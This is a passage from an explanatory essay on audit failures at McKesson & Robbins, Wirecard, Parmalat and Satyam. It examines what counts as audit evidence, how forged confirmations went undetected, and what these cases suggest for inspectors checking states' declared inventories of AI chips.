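# Wirecard, Enron and other audit failures, and what they mean for verifying declared AI chips

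## What auditors check and what counts as evidence

In a financial audit, outside accountants examine a company's accounts and publish an audit opinion, which states whether the accounts present the company's position fairly. In an audit failure, the auditor gives an "unqualified" opinion, meaning one without reservations, on accounts that are badly wrong. Two of the best-known cases are Enron, the American energy trader that collapsed in 2001 with large debts outside its accounts, and Wirecard, the German payment company that collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion in trust accounts proved not to exist. Auditors check accounts that the company itself prepared. Inspectors enforcing an international limit on AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run AI models, would also have to check a list supplied by the party they were inspecting.

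### Who answers for the accounts

A company's management keeps the books and prepares the accounts, and the board of directors oversees management. The main parts of the accounts are a balance sheet, which lists what the company owns and owes on a single day, and an income statement, which shows what it earned and spent over the year. The auditor has the right to see the records and question the staff, and tests part of what management has recorded.

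For companies listed in the United States, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor and agrees the fee. In Germany and Britain, the shareholders vote on the appointment. In all three countries, the audited company pays the auditor. The people who rely most on the audit opinion, such as lenders and small shareholders, usually have no dealings with the auditor.

Management is responsible for the accounts. The American Institute of Accountants wrote in 1939, in a text that opens its *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), that management must record transactions properly and safeguard the assets, and that the auditor is "in no sense" an "insurer or guarantor". The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose auditing standards many countries outside the United States use, divides responsibility the same way. In its *International Standard on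 Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), it gives management and the company's board the primary duty to prevent and detect fraud.

An auditor who issues an unqualified opinion gives "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free from material misstatement. The IAASB defines reasonable assurance as a high, but not absolute, level of assurance. A misstatement is material if it could plausibly change a decision that someone bases on the accounts. For a company with €100 million of assets, an auditor might set the threshold near €1 million, but a much smaller misstatement can be material if a director made it deliberately.

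Auditors can promise only so much, because they work from samples and because people who commit fraud hide it. The IAASB accepts that even a properly planned audit may miss a material misstatement. It considers the risk higher for fraud than for honest error, and higher for fraud by managers than by other employees, because managers can alter records and override the controls meant to prevent fraud. It also says that these limits don't excuse an auditor who accepts unpersuasive evidence.

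According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), a staff paper on the revised standard, some accountants asked the board to state outright that auditors are not responsible for detecting fraud. The board refused. An auditor who vouches that accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from fraud or error, has to look for both. The paper acknowledges that auditors have no legal power to search premises, seize documents or interrogate anyone.

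### Four claims about an asset

Here is the balance sheet of an invented wholesaler of medical equipment, in millions of euros.

| What it owns | | What it owes | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in the bank | 20 | Bank loan | 35 |
| Owed by customers (receivables) | 30 | Owed to suppliers | 25 |
| Stock in the warehouse | 40 | | |
| Warehouse building | 10 | Left for the owners | 40 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

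When management publishes a table like this, it makes several distinct claims, which auditors call assertions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditing listed companies in the United States, sorts them into five categories in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence. Four matter most here, and the fifth covers how the accounts classify and describe each item.

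Existence is the claim that an asset listed in the records is actually there. If half the crates in the warehouse are empty, the company has €20 million less stock than it recorded, and the owners' share falls from €40 million to €20 million. Ownership is a separate claim, because the crates may be full but belong to a manufacturer who left them there for sale on commission. Valuation is separate too. The company may own every machine, but if hospitals no longer want the model, stock listed at €40 million would sell for €15 million.

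Completeness is the claim that the records include everything they should. Suppose the wholesaler borrowed another €30 million, lost it, and recorded neither the loan nor the loss. Every asset and debt in the table would be genuine, but the owners would have €10 million instead of €40 million.

To test existence, auditors pick a line in the stock list, such as 200 infusion pumps in aisle 14, and go there to count them. To test completeness, they work in the other direction, from the world to the records. They pick a crate on the floor and look for it in the list, or take a bill that the company paid in January and check whether the debt was already in the December accounts.

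Testing in the wrong direction is worse than testing too small a sample. If 5 percent of the lines in a long stock list are invented, a random sample of 60 lines will contain at least one invented line with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. But no sample from the list, even one of 6,000 lines, can reveal a warehouse that the list omits. This is why the PCAOB makes the relevance of evidence depend partly on whether the auditor designed the test to catch overstatement or understatement.

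Even in a test of existence, the 95 percent is only the chance that the sample includes an invented line. The auditor still has to recognize that the line is invented, which depends on what the auditor accepts as proof.

### Which evidence is worth more

The PCAOB does not print a single ranking. It gives comparisons that hold "in general": a knowledgeable source independent of the company is better than a source inside it, evidence that the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence that comes through someone else, and an original is better than a copy. Put together, they suggest roughly this order, from strongest to weakest:

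1. The auditor's own observation, such as counting the pumps.
2. An external confirmation, meaning a reply about a balance or asset that an outside party (the confirming party) sends directly to the auditor. A bank's letter stating the wholesaler's balance is the standard example.
3. An outside document that the company hands over, such as a bank statement from its own files.
4. An internal memo, for instance a manager's note explaining why a customer is sure to pay.
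5. A spoken assurance.

The order is a rule of thumb, and even the highest-ranked evidence has weaknesses. Observation covers only the time when the auditor is watching, and the PCAOB warns that people may work differently during that time. A confirmation is only as reliable as the auditor's grounds for believing that the confirming party exists and wrote the reply.

The second and third kinds of evidence are easy to confuse because a bank statement looks the same whoever delivers it, but a company that passes one on has had the chance to alter it. When a company gives its auditor outside information in electronic form, the PCAOB now requires the auditor to find out where the company got it and to test either whether the company changed it or the controls that should prevent changes. Staff of the accounting firm Rödl & Partner examined the Wirecard audit files for the German parliament, and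 the firm's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* went further. It gave emails from an outside business partner no more weight than internal company papers, because the emails had reached the auditor through Wirecard's executives.

Questioning company staff ranks at the bottom of the list and is never sufficient by itself. The PCAOB also states that gathering more evidence of the same kind does not compensate for its poor quality.

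### The presumption that documents are genuine

Most of what auditors read comes from the company, and they do not have to prove that each document is authentic. Under the older wording of ISA 240, which the Australian standard-setter, AUASB, uses in its own version, auditors "may accept records and documents as genuine" unless they have reason to believe otherwise. If something suggests that a document is false or that someone has secretly changed its terms, the auditor must investigate. German auditors work under an equivalent rule, according to Rödl & Partner. The PCAOB similarly does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but it requires them to adapt their procedures when conditions suggest a forgery.

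This presumption is now in dispute. The IAASB has dropped the sentence from the revised ISA 240, which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, but kept the same idea in ISA 200, its standard on the overall aims of an audit. According to the IAASB staff paper, audit firms objected that the deletion might seem to widen their responsibility for authenticity. Regulators wanted the board to delete the passage in ISA 200 as well, but the board left that question to a separate project.

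The deletion probably changes less than either camp suggests. Auditors still don't have to design tests specifically to find forgeries, and their duty to investigate begins only when something looks wrong. This sensibly avoids unnecessary work when a company handles a million honest invoices a year. But because a competent forger tries to make everything look normal, it is a weak defence against forgery.

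### McKesson and Robbins

The rules that require auditors to visit warehouses owe much to a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Its president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, a convicted fraudster. Three of his brothers helped him under false names, two inside the company and one outside. Alongside the company's real business, they invented a trade in crude drugs. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings of December 1940, which appear in its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), the company's 1937 accounts listed more than $87 million of assets, of which about $19 million was fictitious: $10 million of stock, $9 million of receivables and $75,000 of cash.

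On paper, McKesson bought the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who kept them in their own warehouses, so no drugs ever had to enter a McKesson building. An agency called W. W. Smith & Company supposedly sold them to customers abroad, and a Montreal banking firm, Manning & Company, supposedly paid the suppliers and collected from the customers. All seven firms were inventions or fronts, and the brother outside the company ran their offices, mailing addresses and bank accounts.

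The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., had worked for Coster's businesses for 14 years. Time's *ACCOUNTING* quotes a Price, Waterhouse man as calling the crude-drug department "the best-run department in the business" when he heard it was a fantasy. A confidential letter to members from the American Institute of Accountants (1939) describes the auditors' checks. They compared stock lists with the running stock records, prices with purchase invoices and trade journals, and customers' balances with sales invoices and shipping notices. Everything agreed, because the same people had forged all of it. Letters confirming the stock, supposedly from the five suppliers, came by post directly to the auditors' offices, but these were forged too. The auditors did not write to the customers, because Coster had asked them not to and the accounts looked excellent, with no bad debts.

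The 1937 audit took 21,000 hours. The SEC estimated that about 97 percent of the auditors' time went to the other parts of the company, which would leave some 600 hours for the two units with the invented trade. More hours might not have helped. Price, Waterhouse argued that conspiracies led by a company's own president were too rare to justify the cost of guarding against them. Others inferred that only a check of every transaction would have exposed this conspiracy. The SEC rejected both positions. It replied that a complete check by the same staff would only have covered more of the same fictitious documents. It found that the audits had largely followed accepted practice at the time but lacked vigilance, and that auditors needed to test the records against something outside them.

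The American Institute of Accountants had already made two optional steps normal practice in 1939, "wherever practicable and reasonable". Auditors were to attend the company's inventory count and confirm receivables by writing directly to the debtors. The SEC endorsed both steps, and also proposed that directors who were not company officers nominate the auditor and that shareholders elect it. Until then Coster or his comptroller had appointed Price, Waterhouse by letter.

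The new rules would very likely have caught Coster through the letters to customers, since the foreign firms on the list were real and had never done this kind of business with McKesson. Until the middle of 1935, the drugs were supposedly in the company's own plant at Bridgeport, Connecticut, and a walk through the building might have been enough to expose the fraud. The later stock would have been harder to check because outside custodians supposedly held it. For such goods, the American Institute of Accountants still accepted a written confirmation, with "supplementary inquiries" if the amount was large, and Price, Waterhouse already had written confirmations. The SEC recognized this gap and said that when unknown agents carry on a business out of the auditor's sight, the auditor must establish their reliability by completely independent methods.

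A treaty limiting AI chips would probably begin, as an audit does, with a declared inventory, which is a state's own list of the chips and data centers it holds. Inspectors need this list because no outsider starts with a full record of where the chips are, and because it gives them specific quantities and addresses to test and hold the state to. The state would be responsible for the list, as management is responsible for a company's accounts, and inspectors would have to look for evidence that the state could not simply fabricate.

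## Existence: how Wirecard's trust-account balances passed the audits

McKesson & Robbins claimed to keep nonexistent drugs in other firms' warehouses, and its auditors relied on letters from those firms. Wirecard likewise claimed that outsiders held its missing €1.9 billion in trust accounts, which a trustee holds for someone else. Its auditor, EY (Ernst & Young), is one of the four largest accounting firms in the world and had eighty years of rules on external confirmations to draw on. EY still gave Wirecard unqualified opinions for almost a decade before the collapse, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

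The most detailed account of those audits is based on EY's own files. In March 2021 a German parliamentary committee of inquiry appointed four accountants from Rödl & Partner, led by Martin Wambach, to read them. The team had a month, and later three more weeks for a supplement on the 2018 audit. It worked in EY's Berlin office, on sealed laptops that allowed no downloads, and concentrated on the accounts for 2014 to 2016. It followed the accounting profession's rule of "not documented, not done", so it treated any check not recorded in the files as one EY had not made. The team could not rule out that other papers existed, and it expressly gave no verdict on any of the audits as a whole.

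### A business run through partners

When a customer pays by card on a website, a payment service provider carries the data. An acquirer, usually a bank, collects the money from the card organisation and passes it to the merchant, minus a fee. If the merchant never delivers the goods and cannot refund the customer, the acquirer has to pay, so it holds back part of the merchant's takings for some months as security.

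Wirecard did both jobs itself for many merchants, through its own bank. For others, partner firms called third-party acquirers supposedly processed card payments on its behalf. The three most important were Al Alam in Dubai, PayEasy in the Philippines and Senjo (formerly Rising Sun) in Singapore. EY's working papers gave two reasons for the arrangement. Wirecard's bank had no licence in some of the merchants' countries, and some merchants sold pornography, dating, gambling or health products. Wirecard could have lost its Visa licence by taking on too much business of that sort, and it also preferred to have no contracts with these merchants, to protect its reputation. These reasons gave a plausible commercial explanation for why so little of the business left any trace at Wirecard itself.

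On paper, Wirecard found the merchants, looked after them and bore the losses if the merchants failed, while the partner handled the payments and owed Wirecard a commission. In EY's worked example, the merchants pay fees of 5, and the partner keeps 2 for its services and owes Wirecard 3. Wirecard recorded revenue of 5 and costs of 2, although it would receive at most 3. In 2014 the partner business made up half of the group's revenue, about two thirds of its receivables and three quarters of its operating profit before depreciation. In 2015 it accounted for €376 million of the group's €771 million in revenue. According to The Irish Times, Wirecard's administrator later concluded that the business had probably never existed.

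EY studied this business closely and set out its understanding in a March 2016 memorandum that ten experienced accountants wrote or signed. It also had Wirecard's chief financial officer and head of accounting sign a supporting paper to show that they agreed. Rödl & Partner credited EY with a very good grasp of how much the partners mattered to the accounts. But it found that the files contained no contracts between the partners and the merchants or between the partners and their banks, and no correspondence showing that Wirecard had ever looked after a merchant. EY had accurately described how the business was meant to work but had little evidence that it actually worked that way.

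### From unpaid commissions to cash

The contracts obliged the partners to pay each commission after six to nine months, but they seldom had to. Because Wirecard had promised to cover losses caused by the merchants, each partner could demand security from it. One part was a fixed deposit, which for Al Alam began at €10 million and later rose to €20 million. Another part grew with the business and equalled a third of all payments that customers had made in advance, such as for subscriptions, over the past twelve months. When a commission fell due, Wirecard and the partner relabelled the debt as security instead of moving any money.

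A partner had to pay Wirecard only if the unpaid commissions and the security it already held together exceeded the security required. Suppose a partner must hold 100, already holds 80 and now owes a commission of 15. The total is 95, so it pays nothing. If the business then grows by a third, the required security rises to 133, and the partner also keeps the next commission of 20 because the total is only 115. As long as the business grew fast enough, Wirecard could report ever higher profits while receiving almost no money from them.

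Rödl & Partner could not see the economic sense of the growing security, which was justified only if the risk was large. The merchants were liable for their own failures, and the partners withheld part of the merchants' takings and also held up to nine months of Wirecard's commissions and the fixed deposit. EY's papers up to 2018 recorded no case in which Wirecard had had to cover a loss, and every year they repeated the same sentence stating that management had identified no liability risks.

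At first the partners had no duty to keep Wirecard's money apart from their own. Wirecard's executives said they held regular meetings to make sure no partner spent it, but they kept no formal record of these checks. From 2015 the money was supposed to go into trust accounts run by Citadelle Corporate Services, a trustee in Singapore. This looked like an improvement because an outsider would now guard the money.

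It also improved the balance sheet, because Wirecard booked the trust accounts as cash, which raises fewer questions than receivables. A receivable is a customer's promise to pay, so readers of the accounts will ask how old it is and whether the customer can pay. In July 2015 the Financial Times had pointed out that Wirecard's receivables were growing faster than its sales.

EY at first doubted that the balances counted as cash. Under international accounting rules, cash must be available to meet a company's short-term obligations, and a company cannot freely spend money that it has pledged as security. EY therefore concluded in one working paper that the trust accounts belonged among "other financial assets". A later memorandum reversed this on the grounds that Wirecard could, with the partners' consent, replace the money with a bank guarantee within three months, and that a company in such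 good financial health could always get one. Rödl & Partner found no document showing that any bank had offered a guarantee or would have offered one. In 2017 Wirecard and the partners changed the contracts so that Wirecard could withdraw the money unless a partner had registered a claim. For 2018, all the partners confirmed that they had no claims, and Rödl & Partner accepted that EY then had formally sufficient evidence to classify the balances as cash.

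The dispute was only about whether pledged money should be classified as cash, which presupposes that there is money in the account.

### PayEasy, March 2015

Before the trust accounts were set up, EY had already looked into whether PayEasy, Wirecard's partner in the Philippines, existed. At the end of 2014, PayEasy owed Wirecard €62.5 million, about 18 percent of the group's receivables, and accounted for about 13 percent of the group's revenue. EY went beyond a routine audit and asked its own forensic staff to find out whether PayEasy and other foreign business partners legally existed, were independent of Wirecard, had no record of misconduct and were financially stable.

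On 4 March 2015 a forensic consultant in Germany asked colleagues in Manila for help. Wirecard had supplied an address, a unit in the Burgundy Corporate Tower in Makati City. The website that seemed to be PayEasy's did not work, and most of the links on a second site with the same logo were dead.

Five days later a member of EY's Philippine staff reported back after visiting the tower. PayEasy was not a tenant there. The building's administrators remembered a company of that name but did not know when it had left or where it had gone. The Philippine trade department had no registration for PayEasy.

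On 13 March the same employee reported that the Philippine Securities and Exchange Commission did have PayEasy on its register but could not say whether the company was still active. The newest document on file dated from 2011 and gave a different address, in Parañaque City, and a telephone number that was always busy.

That same morning, EY also received an explanation through Wirecard. Someone signing as Carol Sy, financial controller of PayEasy, had emailed Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer. Three minutes later, Marsalek forwarded the email to Burkhard Ley, the chief financial officer, who sent it to EY's audit team 28 minutes after that. According to the email, the commission's online register was incomplete because PayEasy's original file was still in a paper archive at a regional office. The files do not show how PayEasy had learned what EY wanted to know. Rödl & Partner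 inferred that EY had put its questions to Wirecard's management board, which had passed them on.

In an email on 17 March, Sy explained that PayEasy's invoices bore its old address because the collection department had used an outdated template, but the invoices kept that address until September. In another email on 26 March, she sent five figures for 2014 instead of annual accounts, including revenue of $87.76 million and pre-tax profit of $6.36 million, and said the shareholders had agreed to release a limited set. Rödl & Partner calculated from these figures that Wirecard accounted for at least 57 percent of PayEasy's business and possibly all of it. Wirecard should have been able to get the annual accounts of a company that depended on it so heavily without pleading for them.

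EY put the emails in its files. Rödl & Partner found no sign that EY had tried to verify them or had resolved the forensic staff's questions. EY's memorandum on the check still recorded no findings that affected the accounts and ended with "Keine Beanstandungen" (no objections). EY issued its audit opinion on 7 April. Rödl & Partner thought the open question of whether such an important partner existed could have counted as an obstacle to completing the audit.

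What the staff in Manila found conflicted with an email that came through Wirecard's executives, and EY accepted the email. Auditors usually treat their own observation as the strongest kind of evidence and an email passed on by a client's executives as one of the weakest. The findings in Manila didn't prove that PayEasy was a fiction, because the company could have moved without the register being updated.

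After the collapse, EY defended its work by saying that Wirecard was an elaborate and sophisticated fraud, involving many participants around the world who set out to deceive, and that even a very thorough audit may miss collusion on that scale. Auditing standards include the same caveat. But this is a weak defence of the PayEasy check, because EY did not need to detect a forgery in Manila. An employee had already gone to the address and found that the company was not there.

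In 2016 EY's forensic staff found two companies called PayEasy Solutions Inc., which had different registration numbers and addresses but the same married couple as majority owners. A credit report put Al Alam's 2016 revenue at $3 million, but the figures Al Alam gave EY were in the hundreds of millions. EY saw no sign in these results that the partners did not legally exist. That was correct, but anyone can register a company, and registration doesn't show whether it handles hundreds of millions of dollars in card payments.

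### Confirmations, payments, visits and purchases

EY wrote to the debtors, as the American reforms of 1939 had called for. For 2014 it asked a selection of Wirecard's customers other than the three partners to confirm their balances, which totaled €11.3 million, and received confirmation for only 10 percent of that sum. For the rest it accepted internal notes from Marsalek. The three partners, by contrast, confirmed their combined balance of €128.4 million exactly.

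Such agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because the partners also drew up the statements from which Wirecard recorded its revenue. When EY asked a partner to confirm a balance, it was largely comparing two sets of figures from that same partner. McKesson's supposed customers would have denied the debts if asked, but a confirmation letter offers no protection when the debtor is ready to confirm whatever the company needs.

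Incoming payments should have been harder to invent. If a partner pays last year's debt, that is some evidence that this year's debt is real. EY looked for such payments in bank statements, mostly issued by Wirecard's own bank. On 30 December 2014, PayEasy's account with Wirecard was credited with €23 million from a Singapore company called Resource Management Systems. An EY auditor noted in the file that the payer was an unknown third party, but Rödl & Partner found no further work on it. In 2015, a company called Tuscany Capital Advisors paid €10 million on behalf of Senjo. Senjo's managers later told EY that Tuscany belonged to their group, but Senjo's 2018 accounts did not list it as a subsidiary.

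Al Alam's payments were even odder. From 2015 to 2017 this Dubai company paid mostly by cheque, €39.9 million in all. The cheques were printed in German and drawn on Wirecard's own bank in Germany. For one cheque, worth just under €3 million, the transaction slip named Wirecard Bank itself as the issuer. This may have been a clerical error, but if not, Wirecard was itself making a payment that was supposed to come from Al Alam.

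No payment referred to a particular invoice, and the partners' statements listed no invoice numbers, so EY could not trace any sale from a statement to a payment. Rödl & Partner concluded that EY had established the revenue only indirectly, through the confirmation letters.

EY also visited one partner a year: Al Alam in Dubai in 2015, PayEasy in Manila in 2016 and Senjo in Singapore in 2017. The auditors asked about regulation, organisation, risk management, the payments from third parties and links with Wirecard, and the partners showed them parts of their computer systems. EY treated the answers as information from independent outsiders and considered them sufficient. Auditors on such a visit can confirm that a partner has an office and staff who can talk about card payments, but not how many payments the partner processes.

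In 2015 EY made test purchases on merchants' websites, looked for them in Al Alam's system and kept screenshots of the entries. Rödl & Partner at first accepted this as proof that real outside customers existed. Rödl & Partner's *Addendum II* (2021), its supplement on the 2018 audit, was more cautious about screenshots. They do not show whether an acquiring bank and a card network ever accepted a transaction, and the partner company controls what appears on the screen. Even a genuine test purchase is evidence only of that one transaction, and a few of them cannot support revenue of hundreds of millions. The supplement also faulted EY for not properly verifying the payment volume of PayEasy's most important merchant, Escalion, and for not reconciling the figures of PayEasy's other merchants at all.

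Rödl & Partner suggested that EY could have checked the partners' statements by writing to the merchants themselves, or by comparing the statements with the terms Wirecard had on file for each merchant. Some merchants, such as one selling subscriptions to a dating site, might not have answered. But if no merchant had confirmed using Al Alam, EY would have had a reason to doubt Al Alam's statements that it could not have got from Al Alam itself.

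### The letters from Citadelle

Once the trust accounts existed, EY asked Citadelle each year to confirm their balances. Citadelle's replies became the main evidence that the money was there, and Rödl & Partner found problems with many of them.

Citadelle did not address the letters for 2015 and 2016 to EY, and the files do not show that it sent them to EY directly. This matters because a letter that has passed through the audited company does not count as an external confirmation.

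The letterheads of 2016 gave two different email addresses, one of them a Yahoo address. The contact person was sometimes Shan Rajaratnam and sometimes R. Shanmugaratnam. Dates were in the English style at first and in the German style after Citadelle's letterhead changed in late 2016, which is a curious change for a firm in Singapore. The most telling letters are these:

| Date on the letter | What it confirmed | What was wrong |
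|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2016 | An account for Al Alam's business | It named Wirecard Technologies as the beneficial owner, the party for whom the trustee holds the money, but another subsidiary, CardSystems Middle East, had signed the trust agreement |
| 25 May 2016 | €41.5 million for Al Alam at the end of March | The account otherwise belonged only to Senjo's business, and the beneficial owner was now Wirecard UK & Ireland |
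| 2 December 2016 | €97.5 million at 30 November | Someone had inserted the signature and company stamp electronically |
| 2 December 2016 | €84.0 million at 22 November, in the account from the May letter | The signature and stamp were again electronic, the owner was now CardSystems Middle East, and no letter for the year-end followed |

EY probably came closer to discovering the fraud with the letter of May 2016 than at any other point in these years. Trust accounts are meant to keep money separate, but the letter placed one partner's money in another partner's account, and the account's stated owner had changed again by December. Either the trustee was mixing its clients' funds, or the letters were fabricated and their writer had failed to keep the details consistent. Both possibilities called for an enquiry at the bank. Rödl & Partner found no sign that EY followed up any of the inconsistencies.

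R. Shanmugaratnam signed that letter. In a 2016 check, EY's forensic staff had listed someone of the same name as company secretary of Senjo Payments Asia, and an identity number in the documents shows that they were the same person. A company secretary in Singapore handles official filings and may well serve many companies, so the overlap could have been innocent. But it connected the trustee, Citadelle, to a partner whose money Citadelle was supposed to guard. EY had run background checks on the partners, and Rödl & Partner thought this link could have given EY a reason to run one on Citadelle.

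The two letters of December 2016 were PDF files. When Rödl & Partner opened them with the program installed as standard on EY's computers and moved the mouse pointer over the signature and the stamp, a box appeared with the name "Oliver". The file data dated the stamps to 15 and 16 February 2017, ten weeks after the date on the letters. In one of the files, a reader could drag the signature and the stamp across the page. The head of CardSystems Middle East was called Oliver Bellenhaus, but the first name alone does not show that the file refers to him.

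The year-end gap is just as serious. The balance sheet was for 31 December 2016, but even a genuine letter about 22 November leaves more than five weeks in which the money could have gone elsewhere. By the end of 2017 the account no longer served the partner business, and Rödl & Partner found no record of where its €84 million had gone. A payment of €80 million had supposedly arrived in Al Alam's trust account in December 2016, far more than any other payment on record.

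EY's argument about an elaborate deception has more force here than in the PayEasy case, because someone did produce these letters in order to mislead. German auditors are also allowed to presume that documents are genuine until something suggests otherwise, and each defect taken alone has an innocent explanation, such as a new letterhead or a typist confusing two subsidiaries. The letters reached EY months apart and sat in the files of different subsidiaries, whereas Wambach's team could compare them side by side after the collapse. But a typing error does not explain the misattribution of a €41.5 million account. The named owner of the money also changed from letter to letter, so the deception was less elaborate than EY suggests.

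### Why a trustee's word is not the bank's

Even a flawless letter from Citadelle would have been poor evidence that the cash existed. A trustee knows the balance only from the bank, which keeps the ledger. The trustee would also have to answer for any missing money, so one that had spent the money, lent it out or never received it would have every reason to write the same letter as an honest trustee.

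EY sought confirmation of the trust balances from both the partners and Citadelle, and both gave it. Two confirmations are much stronger evidence than one if they are independent. If an auditor puts the chance that each letter is false at 5 percent, the chance that both are false is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400, for independent letters. If the same people are behind both, the chance stays at 1 in 20. Citadelle and Senjo shared a company secretary, which was a reason to fear that the letters were not independent.

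EY has pointed to bank secrecy to explain why it did not ask the bank. The account holder was Citadelle, not Wirecard, so a bank in Singapore could not simply disclose the balance to Wirecard's auditor. But secrecy protects the bank's client, and the client can ordinarily permit the bank to answer. An honest trustee would have had little reason to refuse, and Wirecard had a strong interest in getting it to agree.

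Wirecard was about to entrust hundreds of millions of euros to a stranger, yet the trust agreement gave it no right to monthly statements, a balance confirmation from the bank or even proof that anyone had opened the accounts. The missing clauses were themselves a reason for suspicion, and EY had the agreement in its files.

If Citadelle had refused, EY could still have declined to give an unqualified opinion on money it could not verify. In March 2017 it did warn Wirecard that it might qualify its opinion on the 2016 accounts, chiefly because of a whistleblower's allegations about an Indian acquisition, but it withdrew the warning a week later.

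Bloomberg News' *EY’s Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator* described the report while it was still secret. According to the article, the documents were unreliable because they came from the company and not from neutral parties such as banks. This fits the PayEasy emails and Marsalek's notes. The trustee's letters are a subtler case because Citadelle was an outside party, and an auditor working from a checklist would have counted its letter the same as a bank's. The same substitution could happen with AI chips if a state kept them in data centers run by hosting companies and offered inspectors letters from the hosts instead of access.

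### The 2018 accounts

By the end of 2018 the partner business was much larger than in 2014, but it was paying out less and less money. PayEasy owed Wirecard about €278 million, including advances to merchants, up from €207 million a year earlier. It made only one payment in 2018, of about €15 million. Rödl & Partner noted that Wirecard had booked this payment as a lump sum, without indicating which debts it settled.

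The structure of the business had also changed, at least on paper. Under a new accounting rule, Wirecard could keep reporting the partners' full fees as its own revenue only if it controlled the service the merchants received. It therefore bought the payment platforms of Al Alam and Senjo, effective from the start of 2018, and was to move PayEasy's merchants to its own system. The two purchase contracts had the same technical specifications, the same diagrams and the same price, €6.5 million. The Al Alam contract even contained the wrong company's name. Rödl & Partner could not understand how the signatories had missed this, and thought EY should have noticed both this and the matching prices.

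Before the purchases, EY might have argued that the partners' computers belonged to someone else, although for the 2014 to 2016 audits it had obtained control reports on SIX Payment Services, an outside firm that processed payments for Wirecard Bank. After the purchases, Wirecard owned the platforms through which the disputed business was supposed to run. Examining them could have shown whether the transaction volume existed and whether banks and card networks had accepted it. Rödl & Partner found no such examination in the files for 2018.

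EY did plan a test of the cash. Normally an auditor would pick some invoices and trace the payment of each one into the bank account. That was impossible here, because the partners supposedly paid round sums into the trust accounts without naming any invoices. EY instead compared the totals with Citadelle's balance letter and recorded that it had completed the test without objections. The same letter was therefore the evidence for both the balance and the payments that had supposedly produced it.

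It was also the weakest letter so far. It did at last carry EY's address, but it was dated 12 April 2019, and EY noted that it had arrived by email on 11 April. The trustee's stamp lacked the full stops used in earlier years. Above all, the letter gave amounts without account numbers, so even a cooperative bank could not have identified the accounts. The files again did not show that Citadelle had sent the letter directly to EY. Rödl & Partner judged that the missing numbers and the other discrepancies could justify doubts about the letter's reliability, and it found no sign that EY had looked into them.

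EY also did not compare the balances with the bank's published annual reports, though Rödl & Partner suggested it could have. At a large bank, that would have been a weak test, since even very big deposits may not stand out in the total. Writing to the merchants would have been a more precise test, but EY did not do that in 2018 either.

Later in April 2019, EY issued an unqualified opinion on Wirecard's 2018 accounts, which recorded the trust balances as cash. The opinion included a separate note about a whistleblower's allegations against the company.

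## Authenticity: forged bank confirmations and control of the reply

Whether Citadelle wrote its letters is a separate question from whether the trust accounts held any money, since even a forged letter can describe an account that is full. A reply is authentic if it came, unaltered, from the party named on it. An authentic reply is still of little use unless that party knows the answer and gives it truthfully.

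### The path of a confirmation

Suppose an auditor wants to confirm the €20 million that the medical-equipment wholesaler claims to have in the bank. The wholesaler can interfere at every step.

1. The auditor chooses which accounts to ask about, usually from the company's own list. The company can leave an account off the list or add one that does not exist.
2. A director authorises the bank to answer. The director can refuse or stall.
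3. Someone looks up the bank's address. If the company supplies it, the request may go to the company's own accomplice.
4. The request travels to the bank. Company staff who offer to post it can throw it away.
5. A bank employee looks up the balance, fills in the form and signs it. The company can ask a friendly employee to write down a different number.
6. The reply travels back. If it passes through the company, someone there can alter or replace it.
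7. The auditor compares the reply with the books. If they disagree, the company can offer an excuse or arrange a second, "corrected" reply.

Auditors learn to mail the confirmation request to the bank themselves and have the reply sent directly to their own office. This protects the request and reply in transit, but not against a false address, a dishonest bank employee or an auditor who explains away a discrepancy.

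### Parmalat's account at Bank of America

Parmalat, an Italian dairy company with 36,000 employees, sold more than $1 billion of bonds to American insurance companies between 1997 and 2003. According to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint*, Parmalat's managers hid losses and worthless receivables in shell companies throughout that time. In 1998 they set up a shell called Bonlat in the Cayman Islands and immediately moved about €1.5 billion of nonexistent assets into it from two older shells. By September 2003 Bonlat's unsupported assets had grown to €8.6 billion. Fausto Tonna, Parmalat's chief financial officer, admitted that Bonlat's assets were entirely invented and that its books and bank statements were fabricated.

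Bonlat's 2002 accounts listed €3.95 billion of cash and securities in an account at Bank of America in New York. Its auditor, Grant Thornton, relied on a confirmation in the bank's name dated 6 March 2003. The CFO's *Parmalat* reported that Italian prosecutors confirmed the forgers had used a scanner to make Bank of America documents.

Investors had wondered for years why Parmalat kept borrowing when it had so much cash. In April 2001 the company assured them in writing that most of its cash was in high-quality investments in "solid European jurisdictions". Within two years its accounts showed almost €4 billion held in New York. Late in 2003 Parmalat's auditors raised questions about some of its accounts, and a $100 million bond sale failed, according to the SEC.

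On 17 December 2003 Bank of America's New York branch told Grant Thornton that Bonlat had no account there. It also denied that the March letter was authentic, according to *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?*. Parmalat admitted the shortfall two days later and filed for bankruptcy protection on 24 December. The forged letter had gone undetected for more than nine months, although bank staff could expose it just by looking for the account. Denials from two Philippine banks had the same effect on Wirecard in 2020.

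### Satyam's two sets of letters

On 7 January 2009 B. Ramalinga Raju, the chairman of the software company Satyam, confessed by email to India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). Of the ₹53.61 billion of cash and bank balances in Satyam's books, ₹50.4 billion (roughly $1 billion) did not exist. The overstatement had built up since 2001. Throughout that period Satyam's auditors were Indian firms in the network of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), the successor to the firm that had audited McKesson & Robbins.

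About a third of the supposed money was in a current account at the New York branch of Bank of Baroda. SEBI's *In the Matter of Price Waterhouse and Ors* describes two kinds of statement for this account. The bank emailed true daily statements to Satyam's accounts department. Monthly statements, with extra receipts added, came by internal courier from the chairman's office. The auditors used the monthly statements, which Satyam gave them. They checked that these agreed with Satyam's reconciliation, and that the reconciliation agreed with Satyam's ledger. SEBI accepted that the evidence did not prove the auditors knew about the daily statements.

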